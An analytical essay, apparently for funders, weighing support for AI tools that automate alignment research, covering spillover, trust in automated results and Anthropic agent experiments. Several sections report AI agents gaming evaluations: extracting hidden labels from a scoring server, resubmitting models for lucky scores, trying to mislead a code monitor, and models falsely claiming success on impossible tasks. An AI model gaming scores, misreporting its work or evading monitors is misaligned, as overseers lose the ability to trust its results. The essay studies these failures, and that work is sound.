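### The reply that alignment research has the same problem

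If spillover rules out elicitation tools, it may also rule out a lot of ordinary alignment research. *Alignment and capabilities* points out that the usual definition of alignment can cover skill. A programmer intends a chess program to win, so a version that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. The essay also cites a 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues at OpenAI, which proposed debate between AI systems as a safety method and found that it made image classification more accurate. Safety work can increase sales too. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed someone, so a company that fixed the fault could sell many more.

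The critic concedes this and cites reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, as the standard example of alignment work that also raised capabilities. Still, accepting a side effect is different from aiming for it. One public appeal to stop advancing the frontier of AI "for that direct purpose" explicitly exempted alignment researchers who sometimes do so by accident. Training a model to reason better falls somewhere in between, because it aims for a stronger model but does so for the sake of safety.

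Motivated reasoning can easily distort these judgements. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* observes that most of the ways such work could help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reason their way to any conclusion, and they will want to conclude that their own project does good. Funders should therefore give little weight to an applicant's own estimate of spillover. The same uncertainty makes it easy for an opponent to argue that almost any tool would speed up AI development.

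### Secrecy and rules set in advance

A team could try to limit spillover by keeping its tool private. The critic expects this to be difficult because even a vague description of a technique can be enough to reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues release their main dataset only on request, which makes it harder for a company to train on it unnoticed. But they have published how they built it, and a company could hire its own philosophers to produce a few thousand ratings. The project was also never closed to the labs, since two of the six people behind the index work at Anthropic.

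Outside researchers who work on these tools have to decide whether to share them with frontier labs. In one forum discussion, a reader urged people interested in this kind of work to contact Leike's team at Anthropic, but someone already doing it was unsure whether or when to share the details with a frontier lab. The lab's safety team might use the tool most, but sharing it would also give it to a company that does capabilities research.

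The critic recommends that teams invite outsiders to attack their plans, in public unless the idea itself is dangerous, and register in advance how they will handle risky findings. Before any training begins, and so before it has an exciting result to announce, a team might state which results it will publish, who will decide about the rest and what side effects would make it stop. Stopping rules matter because programmes are hard to close. One reader made this point in reply to a forum essay that claimed ending a research programme is much easier than starting one. The reader said the opposite is often true once people draw salaries from the programme, especially if only specialists can judge the work. Funders could make such a policy a condition of a grant. Inside a lab, the policy would also have to cover the company's own capabilities researchers, who could use an unpublished tool as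 easily as a published one.

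## The objection that automated alignment research cannot yet be trusted

A tool that sped up alignment research and nothing else could still do harm if its faulty results persuaded a lab to release a dangerous model. A more capable tool would produce more research, but that wouldn't help anyone tell whether the research was right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make this argument in detail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They think a lab could automate alignment research in good faith, with AI agents that were not scheming, and still convince itself that a badly misaligned model was safe. A deceptive model could make matters worse by sabotaging the research, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

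### The estimate a lab needs before it releases a model

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of models, each helping people align the next. Before the lab releases the next model, it needs an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of how likely that model is to be scheming. This could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. The estimate has to be both low and calibrated, so if a lab gave many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming. With a badly calibrated estimate, a lab can believe it has aligned its next model when it hasn't, whereas a lab that can't find a way to align the model at least knows it has failed.

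Nobody can safely measure whether a powerful model would turn against people, because that would mean giving it the chance to do so. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, deliberately misaligned models, and signals from inside the network. Judging how much those results reveal about the real model is a hard-to-check task, meaning it has no clear test of success and human judgement of the result is unreliable.

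A task can be vague and still be easy to check. Most people couldn't write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but they agree on whether there is one. They are much worse at judging what an experiment implies. Like Anthropic, Bowkis and colleagues think such judgements are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research, where a benchmark can usually be used to check the result. Even a task that looks clear requires some of these judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to present the results.

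Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement through trial and error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Their mistake wasted effort. Alignment researchers might discover a mistake only when a misaligned model is released, so their first assessment may have to be right.

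### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make errors too, so the objection needs a reason to expect worse from AI. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons. One, which Leike also saw as a problem with his own plan, is that training a model on people's approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Another is that agents make mistakes a person wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under evaluation that it was being tested.

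Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, so a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's. A larger volume of research is also harder to check, because the papers have more hidden connections between them and reviewers have less time for each. Finally, a solution for superintelligent AI may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all, in which case no human reviewer could find an error in them.

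These reasons are not equally well supported. The last is a forecast about future systems, but there is already evidence that models misreport difficult work, and automated alignment researchers have also cheated in experiments. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Because the developers knew the tasks were impossible, they could easily recognise a false claim. The figures therefore show that models sometimes cheat, but not how often cheating would go undetected on a question whose answer nobody knows.

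Errors could also spread if agents begin to design their own measures of success. In Anthropic's April study, people wrote the score that the agents tried to raise. If an agent wrote a flawed score, the flaw would affect the work of every later agent that tried to raise it.

### Ten studies that share one assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten is unreliable.

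To see how much this can matter, suppose a lab initially thinks a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and then runs ten studies on it. A model that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each study. The new model passes all ten. If the studies are independent, a scheming model had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so, and the lab puts the chance that the new model is scheming at about 0.1%.

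Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the assumption that the model can't tell a test from real use, and that there is a 10% chance this assumption is false. If it is, a scheming model recognises and passes every test. Its overall chance of passing all ten is therefore 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101. The chance that the new model is scheming is then 0.101 ÷ 1.101, or about 9%. The lab's estimate was too low by a factor of about 90, although each study's reported result was accurate.

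| Evidence the lab has | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| No studies | 50% |
| Ten independent studies | 0.1% |
| Ten studies that share the assumption | 9.2% |
| Twenty studies that share the assumption | 9.1% |
| Ten that share it and one that doesn't need it | 4.8% |

In this example, doubling the number of similar studies hardly changes the risk, but adding one equally strong study that avoids their shared assumption nearly halves it. Although automated researchers are good at producing many variations on one method, a funder here would gain more from that one study than from a hundred more similar ones.

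A real lab would not know the 10% figure and might not notice the shared assumption. It could base its assessment on a few key papers to keep the connections simple, but then it would have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from forecasting and from safety engineering, where specialists have proposed mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

### Starting with research that people can check

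Carlsmith is more hopeful in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, because he thinks people can evaluate much of that research fairly well. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model is honest on a test. Other research resembles ordinary science, in which people must interpret results but can run another experiment or check the mathematics when they disagree. People have a good record of judging this kind of work. Their record is much weaker in what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, where they can only think and argue.

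Carlsmith would automate the experimental part of alignment research first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test ways of checking AI's work. They might study whether people judge an argument better when AI breaks it into smaller parts, or whether tools for examining a model's internals can show when to trust it. People could use the methods that worked to check AI's conceptual research.

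He also points out that people judge work partly by its source. Someone who can't follow string theory may still trust a textbook on it because of what they know about the professors who wrote it. A researcher often has good reason to think that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, but has less evidence that an AI is. Research into how models behave in unfamiliar situations could provide some of that evidence.

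Carlsmith's target is an AI as good as the best human experts, so people would not yet have to check the work of a superintelligence. Companies also need better ways to evaluate AI if they want to automate biology or business strategy, and he expects them to spend heavily on the problem. He warns that they could solve it too late if AI automates capabilities research first.

One reader objected that conceptual judgement is part of ordinary science too. Two experiments can give different values for the same quantity because one isn't measuring what its authors think. If an AI points out the mistake, people can usually confirm it, but if the AI reports that a paper has no mistakes, they can't easily tell whether it missed one. Carlsmith replied that this problem would hold back capabilities research as well, so companies would have an incentive to fix it.

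Carlsmith differs from Bowkis and colleagues mostly on the final assessment. He agrees that combining the evidence into a risk estimate is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that, for the first trustworthy automated researcher, people can do most of it without major conceptual advances. However, the lab in the ten-study example went wrong at this step, even though its experiments were good.

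Carlsmith's account supports spending on research tools now. He thinks a capable and well-meaning model might still fail at alignment research because the field is young and offers few examples to learn from, or because nobody has done the tedious work of building suitable scaffolds and interfaces. Funders can help with both problems. On his view, the best tools to fund first would be those for running experiments, especially experiments on ways to check alignment research.

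### Stress tests of unsupervised elicitation

Carlsmith's plan needs methods that work when people can't provide the right answers. One candidate is easy-to-hard generalisation, in which developers train a model on easy questions with known answers and hope the skill carries over to hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data closed 70–100% of the performance gap between using no labelled data and training on hard data. But they could test the method only on questions people had already answered, and the benefit seemed to start shrinking when the hard questions were much harder than the easy ones.

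Unsupervised elicitation uses no human answers. It looks for a pattern in the model's own judgements that might correspond to truth. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true, so one method searches the model's internal activity for a signal that takes clearly opposite values for the two.

Both approaches had done well on standard datasets, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) thought these datasets were too forgiving. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they built harder ones and tested several methods on Llama 3.1, an openly available model. Some methods used prompts, including one that repeatedly fed the model's earlier answers back to it as examples. Others used probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The researchers also tried two improvements of their own: combining the two approaches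 and pooling the classifications of many probes.

The first challenge was a distracting feature that was more salient to the model than truth. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem after reading that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation and changes of tense reduced accuracy much less. In another test, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. For every method except some of the pooled probes, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

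The second challenge was a lopsided training set. A developer who wants to catch malicious computer commands will have plenty of harmless examples and perhaps no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues scored how well each method ranked safe commands above malicious ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It avoided the problem by learning from a separate set of easy examples. It scored 0.87 on the larger version of Llama but only 0.67 on the smaller one. But on the maths problems, some probes did just as well when every solution in the training set was wrong.

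For its third challenge, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would have been confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods was much more confident about the maths. The method that fed the model its own answers marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

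No method was reliable across all three challenges, and the two improvements helped only some of the time. The study is limited because Llama 3.1 was an old model by 2026 and had to answer without reasoning step by step, and because the researchers did not test fine-tuning or the weak-to-strong methods that Anthropic's agents worked on in April. Better methods may exist. The more general danger is that people would use these methods on questions they can't answer themselves, so a failure could go unnoticed until it caused a disaster. A funder should therefore give little weight to a checking tool's score on a standard benchmark unless the benchmark includes challenges like the three in this study.

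### Critics who would not automate alignment research

Some critics would fund neither research tools nor better ways to check them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. According to *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, they discuss a weak version of the labs' plan, in which AI helps people understand whether an AI is aligned, and a strong version, in which AI does all the alignment work.

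Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI can probably help with some interpretability research, but they reject the stronger claim that it could solve alignment for us. In a passage quoted in *If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine*, they argue that only an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses could solve the problem, and that nobody could trust such an AI until the problem was solved. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on their book's website, they "strongly recommend against this entire AI paradigm". They also expect that AIs smart enough to be useful would collude if they were used to oversee one another.

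Other critics reach a similar conclusion without claiming that disaster is nearly certain. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* objects that supporters still haven't agreed on what the automated researchers would do. It compares alignment to an excavation that might be all sand, which enough workers can shovel away, or might have bedrock underneath. If there is bedrock, human-level AI labour would solve many small problems but leave the important ones unsolved. The essay also suggests that the plan may mainly give people advancing capabilities a reassuring story to tell.

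*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that no company should proceed with this method, because the problem is of unknown difficulty, the method has never been tried, and failure would be catastrophic. It calls on labs to admit in their published plans that the risk is unacceptable and to push for global regulation, or a halt until someone can prove superintelligence safe. A funder who agreed would put the money into slowing AI development, particularly since faster AI progress leaves less time to arrange a pause.

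*If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that the first automated researchers need only be agents that people could trust with year-long machine-learning projects, not agents that outdo geniuses. They would align a slightly more capable successor, which would align the next, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. More capable AIs would also put more work into oversight, so each step would not obviously be much harder than the last.

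In the discussion that followed, a critic answered that the risk from small steps still adds up. If alignment had an illustrative 98% chance of surviving each step, it would have about an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and less than a 50% chance of surviving 35. The critic also doubted that solving one alignment problem prepares a system for the next. A method that stops a model from inventing facts may do nothing about its tendency to flatter.

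Neither side has evidence from systems powerful enough to settle this. Carlsmith partly agrees with the critics, since he considers slowing capabilities extremely important even if automation succeeds. But he finds relying on a long global pause no more comforting than relying on automation, and he notes that automated research could produce evidence of danger that helps persuade people to slow down. The critics' case is strongest against a lab that uses the prospect of automated alignment to justify building superintelligence. A foundation that pays for a tool to find errors in safety research isn't making that argument, though a lab might later cite the tool to make it.

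### Paying for better checks

Checking also limits how much time research tools can save. A commenter on *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* argued that experts would need so long to separate good AI research from bad that research was unlikely to go more than three times faster, and might even go slower. Suppose a project takes an expert six weeks to carry out and three to check. Even a tool that did the research instantly would make the project only three times faster, because checking would still take three weeks. Adding a second tool that halved the checking time would make the project six times faster than it was originally. Without the research tool, the checking tool would only cut the project from nine weeks to seven and a half. Better checking tools are therefore worth most once research agents exist, and the labs are building those agents anyway.

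Another commenter replied that people should build tools to speed up the checking, such as probes that flag likely mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to test such tools, mostly on questions that somebody can already answer. Researchers could give non-experts a checking tool and a problem that only experts can normally judge, then see whether the non-experts reach the experts' verdict. They could give an agent the notes from a research project that finished after the agent's training data ends, then compare how it continues the project with what people did. One team could use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find. Outside groups could probably run most of these tests with commercially available models.

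Money spent on checking alignment research can also advance AI capabilities. Carlsmith points out that methods for supervising AI on difficult tasks are central to capabilities research too, and a reliable judge of research quality would be a valuable training signal for any lab. But a test for whether a safety assessment counts the same evidence twice would probably be less useful to a capabilities team.

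A funder can also support both checking and automation. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, now leads Resolution, which is investing heavily in automation, so he evidently doesn't think the paper's argument is a reason to stay out of the field.

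## What experiments show about tuned tools for alignment research

Two studies from Anthropic's Fellows programme are the most direct tests so far of agents set up to do alignment research. In both, the agents raised a numerical score further than people had. The agents were ordinary versions of Claude without special training for the job, and everything specific to alignment was in the instructions, software and tests around them. The results therefore matter to anyone thinking of paying for such software, although only small parts of the studies measure how much the software contributed.

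### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

In the April 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to research weak-to-strong supervision. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the strong student was a Qwen model with four billion. In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The agents could use the teacher's fallible labels but never saw the correct ones.

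The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's performance − teacher's performance) ÷ (best performance − teacher's performance)

The best performance is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best performance is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using the 800 hours of work and $18,000 described earlier. The comparison was uneven because the researchers only tuned existing methods and, if they worked eight hours a day, had about 112 hours between them. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues accept that this essentially turned the final test into a practice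 test, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data.

Results on other kinds of data are better evidence. The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on maths and coding tasks, and could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, with the coding score still twice the human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

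The agents had found too many ways to cheat on the maths and coding tasks, so they did not search for methods on those tasks directly. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

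The failed test on Claude Sonnet 4 is weaker evidence against tuned tools than it first appears. Anthropic's summary calls the method used there the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They do not report a production-model test of the method that scored 0.97. The method they did test improved Sonnet 4's result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they elicited the model's preferences too crudely by making it answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

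### Freedom and fixed workflows

While developing the April system, Wen and colleagues tried giving the agents a fixed workflow: propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, do a quick trial, run the full training and analyse the results. The agents did worse with this workflow than with none. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the workflow pushed them into full training anyway, whereas agents without it ran a small experiment first. Giving the agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also led to much worse results, and many of those ideas sounded principled but didn't work.

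A small amount of direction did help. In the main experiment, each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of each training example. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, and their best score was below 0.7, a little under three times the human baseline.

The comparison of starting points used a full team of nine agents on each side. The findings about workflows come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale or publish scores for. Even so, a funder should be wary of a proposal to build an elaborate research workflow, since giving each agent a sentence of direction costs almost nothing and is better supported by the evidence.

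### The scaffold in the August study

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) left the choice of method open but built much more around the agents. Each run targeted one of ten alignment failures, such as complying with jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training).

A run began with four "librarian" agents, which searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Each entry was a short recipe that another agent could follow. Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searched for recent work, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote a short paper about its choice. It had to write the paper before training anything, and the system then locked the text so that the agent could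 not invent a rationale after seeing the result.

Next, one AI monitor read the agent's code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code did what the paper described. If both approved, the agent trained a small open model and sent it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator kept its hidden test data under a user account the agents could not read and returned only overall scores. The agent posted its result and code to a forum for the other four agents. It then began the next round in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it had already tried. A run could end before its 48-hour limit if scores stopped improving.

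Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that leaves even one benchmark no better than before scores zero overall.

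### Results on ten failures

Scores rose on all ten failures. The improvements ranged from 82% of the gap for deception in one small model to 26% for sycophancy in another. For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up under Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

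These results depended on having several benchmarks. In a separate run on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the agents had only one benchmark to improve on. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. A varied set of tests is therefore an essential part of the tool, and a funder who pays for agents but not for tests may get methods that work only on the benchmark used to develop them.

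The highest-scoring method did not always produce the safest model, either. Petri audits a model's behaviour and scores it from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the top method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each failure, so they can't rule out a slow improvement towards the top. But on this evidence, moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top made models little safer.

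The study's title on Anthropic's research blog said that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The preprint's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title is more accurate, since an agent has nothing to improve when nobody can measure the failure. The undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about are also most likely in work on failures that nobody can measure.

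### Human ideas as rivals and as starting points

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

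This doesn't show that the agents were better researchers. The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents got a score after every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, compared with about four human ideas. Scores are noisy, so the best of 150 will look better than it is. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

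Human ideas did not help as starting points. In 30 runs, the agents began with one researcher's idea, which they had to implement faithfully before changing it. They did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in another 30 runs. Chen and colleagues then tested teams on jailbreaks, giving each team one shared human idea, five different ones or none. Five ideas made the search more varied at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

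This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a great deal, possibly because every agent in August could read the literature survey, so even the unguided runs began with a wide range of human work to draw on. The August experiment tested only whether a person needs to choose the direction, not the broader question of whether agents need human ideas.

People may still matter more when there is no score to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which examines how people direct AI research agents, reports that people are still pivotal in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas for them. Anthropic's agents can't start work until someone has created a benchmark.

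### A loose capability check and some cheating

A method can make a model safer by making it less useful, so the evaluator also tested each model on general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. It rejected a method only if the model's score on one of these tests dropped by more than chance could plausibly explain. With 200 to 300 questions in each test, a method would usually pass if the drop was less than about 11 to 13 percentage points.

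Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that the model is as capable as before. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the reported methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The method for reducing reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success, also lowered the maths score by 10 points. A company selling the model might well refuse to accept losses that large.

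A later experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model included a check for whether the model refused too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring method got 48.0 but failed the check, and the best method that passed got 21.6. Without the check, the agents' best score would have been more than twice as high, mostly because they had made the model less willing to help.

Chen and colleagues also searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 methods, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to imitate a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some methods involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

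The 2.4% figure covers only the cheating that the monitors noticed. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have missed tricks in its own work that it didn't recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model that tried harder to get a high score might tamper with the evaluation itself.

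### What each part of the scaffold was worth

In one of the smallest experiments, and the most useful one for an investor, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search without parts of the scaffold and compared the best scores after 150 methods.

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, literature review and internet | 23.3% |
| No forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| Literature review but no internet | 29.4% |
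| Neither literature review nor internet | 20.7% |

Removing the forum and leaderboard together lowered performance by about six points. Among the agents without internet access, those without a literature review did almost nine points worse than those with one. Both results are plausible, since agents that can see one another's failures waste less time, and agents that know the literature start from better methods.

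But each row is a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a setup, the results varied by more than the gaps in the table. Agents with a literature review did six points better without the internet than with it. Removing the forum appeared to hurt by the same amount, so either difference may be luck. Chen and colleagues call the results suggestive, and a funder could not use them to decide how much a forum is worth.

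The experiment also didn't test the simplest alternative, a single agent with a scoring tool and almost no scaffold. Even the agents without a forum had the separate evaluator, the monitors and a memory file, so the table can't show what the whole scaffold added.

Restricting the methods the agents could try made a larger difference. When they could use only standard fine-tuning on examples, with complete freedom over the data, they closed 4.5% of the sycophancy gap. Allowing one more technique, in which a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher, raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, they reached 26.4% by the end of the full run. These were also single runs, but a 22-point difference is less likely to be due to chance. Like the April findings on workflows, this suggests that limiting a strong agent can hurt its results more than adding aids improves them.

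Research outside alignment suggests something similar. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a controlled test on machine-learning engineering that used the same models and budgets throughout. An ordinary coding-agent environment, where the agent can write and run its own code, accounted for most of the benefit. Imposed search strategies, added autonomy and teams of agents brought no statistically significant gain. Weaker models still benefited from human-designed workflows.

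*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. When choosing training data, a model with a weak scaffold produced only plans, while the same model with a strong scaffold produced effective rules for selecting data. The weak scaffold may have given the model less than a good coding environment does. If so, the two results are compatible, and money spent on getting an agent from a bare prompt to a working environment would bring a large return, much larger than money spent on further refinements.

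### Training a model stronger than the researcher

In most of the August experiments, a strong model improved a much weaker one. Labs will more often need to use their current model to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5's 60-hour attempt to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 was closer to this, since the Opus version scored slightly higher on an index of general ability. The early version had already received some alignment-related training.

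Sonnet 5 could only create training data and had to address all ten failures at once. It tested more than 50 solutions, and the best raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, whereas one published training recipe for an open model uses roughly 300,000 pairs of answers.

The seven-point gap probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did. It had spent 60 hours trying to raise the score on that same Petri audit, which covered only the ten failures, whereas Anthropic's full training has to produce good behaviour in many situations the audit never tests. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Still, the experiment shows that an automated researcher can make measurable progress on a production-grade model,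 which the April study had failed to show.

Confirming that a method works at the scale of a lab's products also takes much more computing time than finding it on a small model. In two other experiments, on open models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, Chen and colleagues gave each of 12 agents eight specialised chips for a week. That comes to about 16,000 chip-hours per experiment, compared with at most 240 for each of the main runs. The agents found their best method for the 72-billion-weight model 80 hours before the end, so nearly half the week brought no improvement.

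### Open-ended questions

Research questions often come without a score, and the same Claude Opus 4.8 did badly on questions of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model learned from.

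Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for chips and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. One called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own. But when an early test failed, they dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and then wrote long papers about negative results. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

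Kirgis and colleagues tried to fix such faults with better tools. They told the agents to spend a minimum time exploring, gave them AI reviewers and asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold after early trials, but none of this solved the main problems. The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the researchers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. Letting the model reason for longer was the only change that clearly helped.

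Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own agent software. The model failed in much the same way, though it used up its entire model budget in just over two days. This makes it less likely that one faulty scaffold caused the failures, but they spent less time refining the second scaffold.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team were publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself without human help, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Even so, the graders' main complaints were about basic choices of data and unsupported conclusions, which would be faults in any approach.

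The three experiments suggest that agents are already useful when someone has turned a safety problem into a good set of tests, and much less useful when they have to decide what would count as an answer. But the scaffolds also differed. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately used general-purpose software, while Anthropic built its own for the problem. The open-ended projects might have succeeded with a better scaffold, or they might have failed with any scaffold because they had no score.

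### The missing comparison

Separating these explanations would require testing a general research agent and an alignment-tuned one with the same model, budget and alignment problems. No such study appears to have been published by autumn 2026. The closest substitutes are the machine-learning engineering test, which had no alignment tasks, and Chen and colleagues' experiment removing parts from a single scaffold. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a method that uses simulated researchers to train agents to work better with people, but the method is for AI research in general.

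Even the scaffold in the August study is only partly specific to alignment. The benchmarks, the instructions and much of the literature survey concern particular safety failures, but the forum, leaderboard, memory file and evaluator would suit any project with a score to improve. If those general parts produced most of the benefit, a team could get the same benefit by giving an ordinary research agent a set of safety benchmarks.

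For problems with a score, the comparison would be affordable. Suppose the tuned agent really is six points better and results typically vary by six points from one run to the next. A standard statistical calculation gives the number of runs that each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6 ÷ 6)² ≈ 16

That makes 32 runs in total. Chen and colleagues have already done 60 runs to test whether human starting ideas help, so 32 is realistic. At the August study's prices, the agents would cost at most $960 a run, or about $31,000 in total, not counting chips. If results varied twice as much, the experiment would need four times as many runs.

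Open-ended problems would be harder to arrange. Having both agents attempt ten unpublished alignment questions once each, at $3,000 per attempt, would cost $60,000 in model use. Kirgis and colleagues found that a careful review takes an expert days, and only people who have already worked on a question can grade answers to it in the same depth. A funder would have to persuade alignment researchers to hand over their questions before publication and then spend perhaps weeks, between them, reading papers that may be poor.

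## How far the gains carry over to capabilities research

The more a tool's benefit comes from its general parts, the more a capabilities team would gain by copying it. Two earlier techniques, one of which came partly from safety research, spread well beyond their original use.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and RLHF

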